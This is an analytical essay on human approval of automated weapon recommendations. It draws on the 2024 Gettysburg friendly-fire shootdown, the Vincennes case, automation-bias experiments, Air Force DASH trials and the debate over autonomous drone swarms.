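At 11:25 p.m. the strike group's lawyer noticed friendly symbols on what the group had taken for a cruise missile. Someone then said over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain, who was supervising the fight for the admiral, gave no order to cease or hold fire for almost five minutes. Both missiles had left within about the first minute. To prevent the second launch, someone on the carrier would have had to speak up within seconds of the first. According to TWZ, other calls to cease fire were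 unheard or ignored.

Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* describes more missed chances. Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, wrote the article in early 2025, months before the Navy released its findings, and relied on unnamed people who knew parts of the story. By his account, one operator on the *Gettysburg* did get a friendly Mode 5 reply from the jet the ship was about to shoot down. The crew then reduced radar coverage for the helicopter, lost the track, and labeled it an incoming missile when it reappeared. Another operator recognized the jet from its radar signals and pressed a button to report this, but the message got stuck in the software. Someone on the carrier said over the air defense circuit that the jet was friendly, but not insistently enough.

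The Navy's findings support parts of this, including the IFF faults, the reduced radar coverage and the weak challenges from others. The stories about individual operators don't appear in the published summaries, so they remain plausible hearsay.

### Who approved the shots

The investigators judged that Captain Hodges's "decision to shoot" was wrong given the information available to the ship. They also found that earlier decisions, some outside the captain's control, had limited Hodges's options, and that Hodges had a poor grasp of the situation, which the team could not help correct. A person therefore approved engaging two tracks that the ship had identified as anti-ship cruise missiles.

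The published accounts do not give the engagement mode. A few phrases in a heavily redacted document fit a mode in which the crew orders each shot, but this is an inference. Under Auto-Special, the Aegis mode that fires by itself, the natural criticism would be that the captain failed to stop the launch. How the crew chose the SM-2 is also not public, though nobody has criticized the choice of weapon.

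The verdict was much harsher than in 1988. Hodges left the command in January 2025, and Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he had failed to assess the total risk that had built up in the strike group. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's press release, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the shootdown only to poor joint training, backup and cohesion, and does not mention the IFF or the data link. Officials discussed the software faults with reporters that day, so the Navy was not hiding them, but anyone who read only the release would think the shootdown was a purely human failure.

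### Misread data and a faulty picture

Checking one number would have shown the crew of the *Vincennes* that the aircraft was climbing. The *Gettysburg* crew might not have been helped by looking harder at their display, because the friendly replies were missing from it. They needed outside information, which they could have sought by, for example, calling the carrier to ask who was still in the air.

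Both captains made the final decision using a summary that others had prepared. Several people reported a descent to Rogers, but they were listening to one another on the same circuit, and Crowe doubted that they had reached that view independently. Their reports were therefore little stronger as evidence than a single report. Hodges had an "unknown" label that seemed to rest on two separate systems, Link 16 and IFF, but both had faults.

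In both cases, crews were also expected to treat an aircraft as hostile until they had identified it as harmless. In 1988, standing orders told them to assume that every track from Iran was an enemy. In 2024, Eyer writes, ships under air attack were expected to kill anything "not positively identified as friendly". Such a rule makes sense when cruise missiles are on the way, but it makes any failure to identify an aircraft, human or technical, a reason to fire.

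Aegis had correct flight data on the airliner in 1988, but letting the system decide would have prevented the shootdown only under some firing rules. The airliner was flying at 198 meters per second when the ship launched. An automatic rule for tracks faster than 600 meters per second would have ignored it, and one with a threshold of 200 would have spared it by two meters per second. A rule that fired at any assumed enemy that came within 12 miles and did not answer warnings would have killed the same 290 people. The system also had the wrong identity for the airliner, which the crew had entered under orders.

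The case for automatic fire is even weaker for *Gettysburg*, because the software would have worked from the same faulty picture. The ship apparently already had one automatic safeguard. According to Eyer, it sends an encrypted IFF query before any missile launch and cannot fire if it receives a friendly reply. That check fails when the software loses the reply. The crew also held fire on the third jet, for reasons that are not public. An automatic rule that matched the first two jets might well have matched the third.

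Neither case shows that automatic fire would always do worse. A rule that blocked shots into the carrier's landing pattern might have prevented the shots at both F/A-18s, but someone would have had to think of it beforehand and accept the risk that an enemy missile could arrive by the same route.

### Repairs since 2024

According to TWZ, a senior officer told reporters that the Navy had spent more than $55 million on correcting Aegis faults between the shootdown and December 2025. Another officer said that the IFF problem also affected ships other than cruisers, and described the Navy as "on a path" to clearing the backlog of software faults, which suggests that the work was unfinished. The Navy also started 15 training initiatives under its surface warfare development center, and the strike group commander who oversaw the investigation recommended sending the report to dozens of units.

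The software repairs address the most dangerous part of the problem, since even an alert sailor cannot see a reply that the computer has lost. But software will have other faults. Eyer writes that the Navy routinely delivers Aegis programs with known defects without telling the ships. A rule requiring that ships get a list of those defects and that each watch tell the next what is broken would cost very little. It is not known whether the 15 initiatives include anything like it.

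More training together would help with a different part of the chain, but it depends on ships being available. The *Gettysburg* missed most of those 45 days because it was needed elsewhere, and the Navy is short of cruisers.

There is almost no public evidence on whether the repairs have worked. The Navy has not published test results for the corrected IFF software. The display faults that the Pentagon's test office reported in March 2026 are a separate problem. The Navy's count of its most serious aviation and ship accidents reached a ten-year high in 2026 (Ceder, 2026, *US Navy reports highest number of Class A aviation, afloat mishaps*). That count covers accidents of every kind, so it can't show whether Aegis crews identify aircraft better.

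In March 2024, nine months before the shootdown, *US Navy making Aegis updates, training changes based on Houthi attacks* (Eckstein, 2024) reported that the Navy and Lockheed Martin had already sent new software to destroyers fighting the Houthis. The Navy can evidently change Aegis quickly when it knows what to fix, but it seems to have grasped how widespread the IFF fault was only after the *Gettysburg* had fired.

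A long period without another such shootdown would also prove little, because they were already rare. US warships had been fighting in the Red Sea for about 14 months before the *Gettysburg* hit the F/A-18. In the other known case from that campaign, a German ship fired at an American drone in February 2024 and missed because its radar malfunctioned, according to Business Insider. Better evidence would come from exercises in which testers secretly disable a ship's IFF display, send friendly jets back during a simulated raid, and count how often the crew fires.

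## Experiments on people reviewing machine recommendations

In an experiment, researchers know which recommendations are wrong and can count how many people follow them. Investigations of shootdowns cover reviews that failed. They can't be used to work out what share of errors a review catches, because nobody counts the bad recommendations that crews reject.

### Choosing a target and a unit to attack it

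Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman published an experiment in 2007 that comes close to weapon-target pairing, although it was set in a land battle. Participants looked at a map of enemy units, friendly units and a headquarters. They had to pick the most dangerous enemy and the friendly unit that should attack it. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007), in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, describe the four kinds of help that the software gave:

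- a list of possible pairs with distances and other data, but no ranking
- a ranked list of all the pairs
- the three best pairs
- the single best pair

The software's advice was right 80% of the time in one condition and 60% in the other.

People chose more accurately with correct recommendations than with none. Accuracy improved most when they saw the single best pair and least when they saw an unranked list. Correct recommendations also made them faster.

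When the advice was wrong, accuracy fell sharply with all three kinds of recommendation, but not with the unranked list. The drop was larger with the 80% software than with the 60% software, presumably because people check less when errors are rarer. Crocoll and Coury had found a similar pattern in 1990 in an air defense task, where imperfect software hurt performance more when it recommended an identification than when it only gave information about the target.

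Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo conclude that software can safely automate the gathering and analysis of information to a high degree, but should automate decisions only moderately unless it is perfectly reliable. The experiment supports the first conclusion better than the second, because a ranked list is about as moderate as a recommendation can be and it still misled people. Missile defenses in service automate more than that. The same paper describes THAAD as highly automated through the choice of action, with a person controlling only its execution.

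Mary Cummings, an engineer who studies how people supervise automated systems, found something similar with an interface for the Navy's Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile that controllers can redirect in flight. When an urgent target appears, the controller must quickly choose which missile to send. In a test with a simple mock-up, more automation did not necessarily improve the controllers' performance, and there were signs of automation bias.

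### How often people caught a wrong pairing

Parasuraman, de Visser and colleagues (2012) reported actual rates from a later experiment with the same map task in *Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype Identifies Individuals Less Susceptible to Bias*. They tested 100 adults aged 18 to 28. Each decision involved three enemy units and six artillery units that could attack them, and participants had 10 seconds to decide. The software recommended one pair, and participants could click a button to see the distances it was based on.

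Each participant did 50 trials alone, then 50 with software that was always right, then 200 with software that was right 80% of the time. The researchers told participants beforehand that the software was highly but not perfectly reliable.

The study was mainly about genetics. The researchers picked two groups of 50 from 795 people, based on variants of a gene that affects the balance of two chemical messengers in the brain.

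| Percentage of correct decisions | Low enzyme activity | High enzyme activity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No software | 83.9 | 82.5 | 83.2 |
| Software always right | 94.0 | 93.6 | 93.8 |
| 80% software, when right | 90.8 | 90.6 | 90.7 |
| 80% software, when wrong | 86.5 | 75.4 | 81.0 |

Over all 200 trials with the imperfect software, people were right about 89% of the time, compared with 83% when they worked without it. The software alone would have been right 80% of the time. Practice may explain some of the people's improvement, because the trials without software always came first.

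The participants corrected about four fifths of the wrong recommendations but changed about 9% of the right ones to wrong ones. In a typical run of 200 trials, this left about 8 errors from the 40 wrong recommendations and added about 15 from the 160 right ones, so most of the final errors came from rejecting right recommendations.

People also differed a lot in how they responded to wrong advice. One group became 7 points less accurate than it had been without the software, while the other became slightly more accurate. The second group checked the distances more than twice as often when the advice was wrong. Both groups almost never checked while the software was always right.

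The genetic explanation is tentative, because single-gene findings from samples this small often fail to replicate, and Parasuraman and colleagues themselves call for larger studies. The link between checking and accuracy is more useful here, but it doesn't prove that checking caused the better decisions, because people may have checked only after something looked odd.

### West Point cadets identify aircraft

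Approval involves other judgments besides pairing, and a person probably adds more to at least one of them. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested identification rather than pairing. The participants were 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and a comparison group of 702 members of the public from nine countries who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

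Each participant saw ten aircraft and had 7 or 10 seconds to judge from each one's wings and tail whether it was friendly or enemy. In most trials, an AI or a human analyst then gave advice, and the participant could keep or change their answer. The error analysis used the five easier aircraft, whose pictures showed enough to tell which side they were on.

When the AI was wrong, cadets switched to its answer in 8.3% of trials, and members of the public did so in 18.2%. These figures are adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. The cadets' rate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.4% to 12.1%, but the gap between the groups is fairly clear.

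Kahn and her co-authors suggest that military education explains the difference, but acknowledge they cannot prove it. Motivation could also explain some of it. The public got only 52% right in practice, while the cadets got 77%. With two possible answers, 52% is barely better than guessing, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The public also took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after AI had become much more familiar.

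The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which would be a serious problem for air defense. That figure is probably much too high, because the analysis seems to include trials in which the cadet already agreed with the AI. A cadet who was right from the start and kept the answer would then count as having rejected good advice. With 236 cadets, five easier aircraft each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, there should be about 524 trials with correct AI advice, and the analysis used 516, nearly all of them.

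The same problem makes the 8.3% somewhat too low as a measure of how persuasive wrong advice was, because a cadet who had already made the same mistake as the AI could not switch from a correct answer to a wrong one.

### The Air Force's DASH experiments

In 2025 the US Air Force began testing software with professional crews in a series called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. For the second sprint, in July, six companies and one Air Force team had two weeks to build software that would pair each target with the best available weapon. The scenario was mainly an air attack on an enemy, but the options included THAAD batteries and Navy destroyers.

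| Exercise | People without the software | The software, or people using it | Published evidence on errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 2, July 2025 | 10 or 16 minutes | About 8 seconds | Error rates similar to people's |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | About 19 minutes | Under a minute | 97% of options viable for the best software, 48% for people |
| MASH, May 2026 | 50 to 60 minutes per task | Five or six tasks in that time | None |

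Accounts of DASH 2 all describe the software as much faster than people, but they differ on how much faster it was and how many more options it produced. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the software made recommendations in under ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as people did. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Major General Robert Claude said the software produced ten options in 8 seconds and people produced three in 16 minutes, which makes the software 120 times as fast. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team that led the exercises, said it was 16 times as fast, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025). The officers may have been describing different products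 or different parts of the task.

The quality of the recommendations was a bigger problem than their speed. One company's software produced valid recommendations about 70% of the time, though Ohlund said a single fix would have raised this above 90%. Claude described an option that paired a target with an infrared weapon in cloudy weather, when the weapon's sensor would not work well. An operator who knows the weapon and the forecast can catch that mistake quickly, but only by checking the pairing itself instead of relying on its rank.

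Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems, or roughly 300 per problem. An operator who spent two seconds on each solution to a single problem would need ten minutes, which is how long one participant said the whole task took without software. In practice, people look at the top of the ranked list, so the ranking largely determines which solution they choose.

DASH 3 tested whole plans, including routes, fuel and supporting aircraft, rather than single pairings. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that 97% of the best software product's plans were workable, compared with 48% of people's. This comparison favors the software because it sets the best product against people's typical performance. The simulation also left out most of the weather, which had caused trouble in DASH 2. Even so, a gap that large probably reflects a real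 advantage in producing workable plans quickly.

At a 97% rate, a reviewer may still have unworkable options to catch. If each option independently has a 3% chance of being unworkable, a list of ten has a 26% chance of containing at least one.

In May 2026 the Air Force linked three kinds of software in an exercise called MASH. The first identified and categorized what was in the area, the second matched weapons to it, and the third generated plans, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management* (2026). Errors can accumulate across these steps. If each step were right 90% of the time and any mistake spoiled the plan, only 73% of the plans would be sound. A person who reviews only the finished plan may not notice an error in the identification.

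The Air Force Research Laboratory's 711th Human Performance Wing collected data on performance, workload and teamwork in DASH 2 and took part in later exercises. But most of the published numbers come from officers who run or promote the program. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration in latest DASH* describes software that scored each run of another DASH exercise as it happened, but does not report the scores.

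The published results compare software's proposals with people's, or how fast crews worked with and without help. None show how often crews accepted a bad recommendation. A lieutenant in DASH 3 said that some of the AI's outputs were "about 80% solutions" and that this increased her trust. More trust is useful only if operators still notice where the outputs fall short.

### A thousand recommendations

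The value of human review depends on how often reviewers approve wrong recommendations and how often they reject right ones. In a hypothetical case, software makes 1,000 recommendations to fire, and 20 of them are wrong. A reviewer who stops half of the wrong ones and 1% of the right ones prevents 10 bad shots and blocks about 10 good ones (1% of 980).

More generally, let e be the share of recommendations that are wrong. The reviewer stops a share h of the wrong ones and a share f of the right ones. If a bad shot does harm B and a blocked good shot does harm G, the review reduces total harm when

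h × e × B > f × (1 − e) × G.

| Case (all numbers invented) | Bad shots prevented | Good shots blocked | Review helps if a bad shot is worse than |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 10 | 10 | 1 blocked good shot |
| Reviewer stops 80% of the wrong ones | 16 | 10 | 0.6 blocked good shots |
| Reviewer stops 5% of the right ones | 10 | 49 | 5 blocked good shots |
| Only 2 recommendations are wrong | 1 | 10 | 10 blocked good shots |

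Better software makes the review less valuable, because there are fewer errors to catch and more good shots to block by mistake. The reviewer is as skilled in the last row as in the first, but in the last row approval is worth having only if a bad shot is at least ten times as harmful as a blocked good one.

Suppose a bad shot kills two friendly aircrew on average. If each blocked good shot lets through a ballistic missile that would kill five people on average, the review in the first row saves 20 lives but loses 49. If the targets are small drones that would each kill 0.2 people on average, it saves 20 and loses 2. The same reviewer can therefore do more harm than good against missiles but not against drones. Drones also usually leave time to reconsider, so a blocked shot may only delay the interceptor's launch.

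In the map experiment, participants corrected 81% of the wrong recommendations but changed 9.3% of the right ones to wrong ones. At those rates, if the software made 20 errors in 1,000 recommendations, they would correct 16 and introduce 91 new ones. If all errors were equally serious, their review would help only when the software was wrong more than about 10% of the time.

That threshold doesn't carry over directly to air defense. Trained operators would probably spoil far fewer good recommendations, and a spoiled recommendation in the experiment only meant a worse pairing, whereas in air defense it could let a missile through. An operator who trusts the software more blocks fewer good shots but also stops fewer bad ones. To block fewer good shots without missing more bad ones, the operator needs more skill, more time or better information.

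### Changing what the reviewer sees

The simplest way to give reviewers better information is to show how confident the software is. Suppose it marks 100 of the 1,000 recommendations as doubtful, and these include 15 of the 20 wrong ones. A reviewer with the same rates as before who checks only those 100 would prevent 7 or 8 bad shots and block about one good one. Compared with checking all 1,000, this prevents three quarters as many bad shots, blocks less than a tenth as many good ones, and leaves more time for each check.

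The labels have to be informative, though. In the West Point experiment, some advice came with a note that its source had been extensively tested, and some with a note that testing was still under way. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the note described extensive testing. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. But they had randomized the label and the correctness of the advice separately, so cadets could not use the label to tell which advice was right. The result shows that a label can change people's decisions even when it is useless. A confidence score could also be high but wrong if the software calculated it from a false track, like the one described in one account of the 2003 F/A-18 shootdown.

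Showing the raw evidence has the best experimental support. In the 2007 study, people with the unranked list did not become less accurate when the software was wrong, probably because they still had to weigh the options themselves, but they benefited less when it was right. The placement of the evidence also matters, since people in the 2012 study seldom opened it when it was one click away.

The Navy had taken this approach after the *Vincennes* shootdown. Its Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) research program developed displays that gathered the evidence for and against each possible explanation of a track. Such a display would probably have helped the *Vincennes* crew more than the *Gettysburg* crew, because only the *Vincennes* crew had correct data.

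In the 2007 study, showing people the top three options or the full ranked list did not keep them thinking for themselves, as the order of the list was itself a recommendation. DASH 2 also used ranked lists, often with reasons attached, and the reasons reportedly made crews more confident. Greater confidence does not show that crews chose better, because a plausible reason can accompany a bad match. A fairer test would give one group the list with reasons and another group only the list, then compare how many bad matches each accepts. Showing several options may still be worthwhile because it reminds operators of weapons they would not have considered, as one sergeant said the DASH 2 exercise did.

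Asking for the operator's own judgment first prevents the software from influencing it. The West Point experiment did this, which may be one reason so few cadets followed wrong advice. But every participant judged first, so the experiment had no comparison group. The method has a drawback when the software is better than the person, because people tend to stick with an answer they have already given.

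Judging first also takes time, and the 7 to 10 seconds that participants had for their first answer would use up most of a captain's decision time against a ballistic missile in the Red Sea. Judging first is more realistic for a slow, unidentified aircraft, where a person's independent judgment is also more useful. A console could hide the software's label for such tracks until the operator has entered their own, and show the label immediately for tracks that are clearly ballistic.

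### When errors are rare

The software in the map experiments was wrong in 20% or 40% of trials, and about half of the advice to the cadets was wrong. An operator who sees that many errors quickly learns to be careful. Real crews may see hardly any errors in months of watches and drills, even though two of Patriot's 11 engagements in the 2003 war were against friendly aircraft. Both map experiments suggest that people check less as the software improves, so crews in service may catch a smaller share of errors than the participants did.

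Researchers use frequent errors because rare ones take so long to study. If one recommendation in 1,000 is wrong and each takes 10 seconds to review, a person would need 83 hours to see 30 errors. Thirty people could share the work in under three hours each, but each would see only about one error, too few to judge any individual's performance. They would also have to work at a realistic pace for the full three hours, since the experiment should also measure the effects of fatigue.

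It is hard to predict how danger would change the results, because nobody in these studies could die from a missed missile or kill a friendly pilot. Fear might make an operator check recommendations more carefully or approve them faster. Expertise does not guarantee careful review, since Parasuraman and colleagues cite earlier research that found automation bias in experienced pilots as well as novices.

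The Air Force is well placed to reduce this uncertainty because its DASH exercises already have professional crews, a heavy workload and a laboratory that records each run. The organizers could insert a few wrong matches into the software's output without telling the crews, then publish how many wrong matches the crews approved and how many good ones they rejected.

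## What the record implies for drone swarms that share out targets

A swarm of attack drones must solve much the same pairing problem as an air defense battery, except that each drone is both the launcher and the missile. In both, software matches weapons to targets and a person approves some part of the process. But many swarms attack people and objects on the ground, which limits how much designers can learn from the history of Patriot and Aegis.

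### How a swarm divides its targets

As in air defense, one central computer can assign every target, or the weapons can bid for targets. A swarm's central planner may run at a control station or on a lead drone. In a bidding system, each drone's bid reflects its position, battery and warhead, and when one drone drops out, the rest bid again. Janes reports that Apium, a maker of swarm software, has moved the logic from the control station into each craft so a swarm can work without a constant link to the ground.

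A person can approve a swarm's attacks at four points.

| What the person approves | What the software can still change | Nearest arrangement in air defense |
|---|---|---|
| Each attack | Route and timing | Semi-automatic mode |
| The whole plan | Very little, until a drone drops out and the plan has to change | Approving several engagements at once |
| The list of targets | Which drone attacks which target, and in what order | Aegis crew labels tracks by hand, and a rule fires at the hostile ones |
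| The area and the rules | All of the above, plus which objects to attack | Automatic mode |

Approval of a whole plan goes out of date quickly. Suppose each drone has a 5% chance of dropping out in any minute. A plan for three drones has a 14% chance of needing a change within a minute, a plan for eight has a 34% chance, and a plan for 25 has a 72% chance. Most missions with software from the Ukrainian company Swarmer use three drones, some units have used eight, and tests have reached 25, according to SAN's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces*.

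The approval process for Nemyx, Auterion's drone swarm software, is fairly well documented. On January 13, 2026, one operator used it to strike three targets at once with three armed drones at a US military range in Florida. The trial was tied to a Pentagon program called Swarm Forge, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Auterion Demonstrates One-Operator Drone Swarm Strike in U.S. Live-Fire Test*. The operator picked the targets on a screen. The drones, each running the same software, then shared their positions and divided up the work, iHLS reports. Defense and Munitions adds that the operator also authorized the use of lethal force. A person therefore approved the targets and the attack, while the software paired drones with targets. Much of this information comes from Auterion, which sells the software, and the trial was an easy case because it involved only three targets on a test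 range.

Three drones can take one target each from a list of three in six ways, and the operator in effect accepted all six in advance. With ten drones and ten targets, there would be about 3.6 million ways. Accepting every pairing in advance is reasonable as long as everything on the list is a proper target and every drone carries a suitable warhead.

Swarmer's arrangement seems to let the software decide more. According to The Decoder, a person marks the area and authorizes the attack, and the drones choose which of them strikes and when. How much more the software decides depends on whether the person has already looked at the particular position inside the area.

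### Air defense and swarms compared

Air defense could be a precedent for the claim that armies can safely let software attack within set limits, or for the claim that people supervise such software badly. The last column of the table shows how each difference affects the first claim.

| | Air and missile defense | Swarm attacking the ground | Precedent for safe automatic attack |
|---|---|---|---|
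| What it attacks | Incoming missiles, drones and aircraft | Vehicles, positions and people | Weaker |
| Who starts the encounter | Usually the enemy | Usually the swarm's own commander | Weaker |
| Limits on the target set | Objects approaching a defended place | Anything in the chosen area that looks like a target | Weaker, unless the area is small and free of civilians |
| Stopping an attack late | Possible, but often with only seconds to act | Easier, because small drones are slow | Stronger, while the link works |
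| Communications | Operator is usually close to the launcher | Operator relies on a radio link that an enemy can jam | Weaker |
| Changes of assignment | Mostly before launch | Before launch and in flight | Weaker for an approved plan, about the same for an approved target list |

In the earlier example of a thousand recommendations, human review did more harm than good against ballistic missiles. A ballistic missile can be identified by its path, but an army truck moves much like a farm truck. Mistakenly holding fire also usually does less harm in a ground attack, because a drone that spares a parked truck can often come back for it. Human approval is therefore probably more useful for a swarm than for a Patriot battery, though not if the target is a rocket launcher about to fire.

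The main argument for automatic fire in air defense is that the crew has only seconds to act. This argument is much weaker when a commander chooses when to attack and can spend days studying the area and building the target list. It still applies if the swarm hunts for mobile targets that nobody had found beforehand. An army can also create the time pressure itself. Critics at a Washington hearing warned that AI targeting may outpace people's ability to check it, as Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

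A larger search area contains more objects that resemble a target. After the 1991 Gulf War, the US developed LOCAAS, a small flying weapon that could search 62 square miles for missile launchers and attack whatever matched its library of targets. If, to use invented numbers, each square mile held ten civilian trucks and the software wrongly matched one truck in 1,000, a full search would produce about 0.6 wrong matches on average. Searching a quarter of the area would produce about 0.15, and a longer search would add more as new trucks drove in. According to *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Work, 2021), Pentagon leaders had this kind of worry about LOCAAS and never fielded it.

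A drone flying at 180 km per hour needs 40 seconds to cover the last 2 km. The Patriot tactical director who might have saved Lieutenant White in 2003 had perhaps ten seconds. A drone can also turn away and try again, unlike an interceptor, which is lost once aborted. But if 25 drones attack together and the operator needs 8 seconds to check each target, the operator can check only five of them in 40 seconds.

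All of this depends on the radio link. Harper (2026) reports in *Joint Chiefs chairman says U.S. forces must prepare to be ‘hunted’* that General Caine expects US formations to be "jammed across the spectrum". Designers therefore have to decide what a drone does when it loses contact, just as air defense designers have to decide what a system does when its operator does nothing. The drone could fly home, circle or carry on. It is fairly easy to justify letting it carry on for a few minutes against a parked vehicle that a person has just identified. Letting it carry on under a general rule is much riskier, because it may attack something that nobody has seen.

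Swarms also change their assignments in flight. Cherevko (2025) reports in *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* that Swarmer's drones can set the order of attack and adapt when a battery runs low. If a person has approved the target list, changing which drone attacks a target matters little, but adding a target matters more because it involves a new judgment about what the object is.

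A swarm of interceptor drones defending a base against other drones would resemble air defense in almost every respect except its reliance on radio links. How well the air defense record applies to a swarm therefore depends more on the swarm's task than on whether its weapons cooperate.

The claim that people supervise badly carries over to swarms more easily because it concerns the limits of operators, and one person will probably have more to watch. In November 2026 the Pentagon announced progress on software that lets a single operator direct a mixed fleet of uncrewed vehicles. A senior enlisted Navy SEAL said it puts the operator "at the center of autonomous operations", according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). But that operator may still have too little time to judge each attack.

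### The case that air defense lowered the standard

In *Meaning-less Human Control*, the international relations scholars Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts (2021) argue that air defense has already made a thin form of human control normal. They cataloged the automated features of 28 air defense systems and studied five shootdowns. By their account, armies added automation gradually, until the operator's role was minimal but also "impossibly complex". Operators have little to do on most days, then have seconds to second-guess software whose workings they may not understand.

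Bode and Watts think decades of practice have made this an unspoken norm, a shared sense of what is appropriate, though no government announced it as a standard. At least 89 militaries use such systems, and Bode and Watts worry that the norm will undercut the UN talks on autonomous weapons, where many participants want a legal requirement for "meaningful human control". In their view, control is meaningful only if operators understand how the system picks targets, where it tends to fail, and the situation around them, and can both question the system's choice and abort.

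In two of their cases, Russian-made systems shot down airliners. In July 2014 a Buk missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine, killing 298 people. The launch vehicle was apparently working alone, without the command vehicle and larger radar that normally support it. In January 2020 an Iranian Tor-M1 shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, killing 176 people, while Iran's air defenses were on high alert. A Tor-M1 can reportedly launch within eight seconds of identifying a target.

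Both cases support the demand that operators understand the situation, but they are weaker evidence about automation. Bode and Watts acknowledge that the degree of human control over the Buk is uncertain, and a crew with no wider air picture could make the same mistake with a fully manual launcher. They also chose failures to study, so their cases can't show how often operators exercise good control.

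### The case that limits have worked

US forces have used weapons with some autonomy since 1943, when they began dropping a torpedo that homed in on the sound of submarines. Robert Work, a former US deputy defense secretary, argues that the Pentagon has been cautious with weapons that choose their own targets and has restricted them by class of target, search area and time.

His clearest example is CAPTOR, a deep-water mine from 1979 that could detect a hostile submarine and release a torpedo at it without human approval. The risk of a mistake was very low because there were no civilian objects that deep, the mine ignored surface ships, and friendly submarines knew which areas to avoid. These limits made the weapon safe without supervision. On this reading, Patriot and Aegis are also bounded weapons, with the added protection of a person who can take back control when friendly aircraft are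 nearby.

Some work also argues against supervising every step. One US bomb releases 40 small munitions, each of which finds its own armored vehicle within seconds. Watching them all would take 40 operators. If the rules required this, commanders might use unguided weapons instead and hit more bystanders.

The argument about supervision is persuasive for that bomb, but the long safety record is less impressive than it sounds. In many of Work's examples, a person had already chosen the target or a group of targets. Among the weapons that searched for their own targets, an anti-ship version of the Tomahawk missile never saw combat and LOCAAS never entered service. Much of the combat record of bounded autonomous attack therefore comes from air defense, but the body of Work's paper does not discuss the Patriot shootdowns of 2003.

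### What each side makes of the shootdowns

Work attributes the *Vincennes* shootdown to overloaded commanders and thinks better software for combining data might have prevented it. Bode and Watts blame the difficulty of operating a complex system under pressure, and point out that the captain of the *Sides* had the same radar data and held fire. The explanations are compatible because Aegis had the correct altitude and the crew misreported it. But Work's argument supports only using software to help people understand a track, which is different from letting it fire. Bode and Watts connect the false report of a descent with the change of track number, although the ship's tapes suggest that the change could explain only the reported speed.

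Bode and Watts argue that the Patriot crews lacked the time, information and expertise to overrule the system. They see the Army's later reforms as changes in tactics that left the basic arrangement alone. A defender of bounded automation could reply that the bounds were badly set, since narrower criteria for anti-radiation missiles would probably have prevented the Tornado shootdown. That is a good answer in the Tornado case, but it is less reassuring for a swarm, because criteria that separate military from civilian vehicles are harder to write.

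Bode and Watts cite Hawley's work heavily, but he supports only part of their argument. He still favors automation against saturation attacks, and he faults the Army for using Safeguard's automatic mode in Patriot, which operates in very different surroundings. A designer who copied Patriot's modes into a ground-attack swarm would repeat that mistake.

Some opponents of autonomous weapons also accept air defense. In 2020 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots judged that Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome seemed to remain under meaningful human control, because they work within tight limits, attack munitions rather than people, and allow an override. Bode and Watts, who quote this view, reply that an override means little if the operator lacks the time or knowledge to use it. Even if the campaign is right, its reasoning gives little support to a swarm that attacks people across a wide area. Amoroso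 and Tamburrini (2019) similarly argue against one rule for every weapon, because milder control may be enough for some defensive systems but not for attacks on targets of opportunity in populated areas.

A US delegation told the UN talks that an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button" exercises little if any judgment (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020, *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*). Bode and Watts would agree, but they want to protect the operator's judgment at the moment of attack, while the delegation said people can also build their judgment into the automation beforehand. An article in War on the Rocks goes further than the delegation, arguing that a human in the loop sometimes makes things worse, as in the self-defense of ships, and that the appearance of control can distract from better remedies.

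The main question is whether a judgment made in advance still holds when the weapon finds its target. It almost certainly does for a mine in the deep ocean and usually does for a ballistic missile, but for a truck in a town it may not hold for ten minutes. The air defense record therefore gives reasonable support to automatic attack where the limits are as tight as those in air defense. It gives very little support where the limits are loose and an army would be relying on a hurried operator to make up for them.

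Armies appear to be moving away from approving each target. MiGFlug's *The UK's Drones Won't Always Ask Permission to Fire* reports that a British defense plan of June 30, 2026 expects some future weapons to strike without a person approving each target. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) describes a Swedish drone that chose and struck its own target using a map that a person had drawn. A Ukrainian drone developer has described a test in which drones selected and killed targets with no human oversight. Ukraine has not confirmed the test, and Small Wars Journal notes that the country officially does not field such weapons. These reports fit the prediction of a spreading norm, but they don't prove that air defense caused the change. Jamming and the large number of drones would also give armies reason to stop approving each target.

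### Design lessons and the cases that test them

An operator should judge what each target is before seeing which drone would attack it. Like the software that pairs interceptors, swarm software takes its target list as given, so a neat plan is no evidence that the targets are right. This follows from the assignment problem and doesn't depend on an analogy with air defense. In 2003, Alpha battery's officers checked a track's flight data separately and spared White's wingman. The *Vincennes* crew struggled through several extra steps before launch, but these concerned the weapon and prompted nobody to recheck the aircraft. A separate check is also limited by the information available. In the Tornado case, the missile crew sent an IFF query, but the aircraft didn't answer and the crew had no other good source. Swarm software could freely reassign drones among approved targets but would need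 the operator's approval for any new target. Whether swarm operators would judge targets more accurately this way is untested, so that part of the lesson rests on the analogy with air defense.

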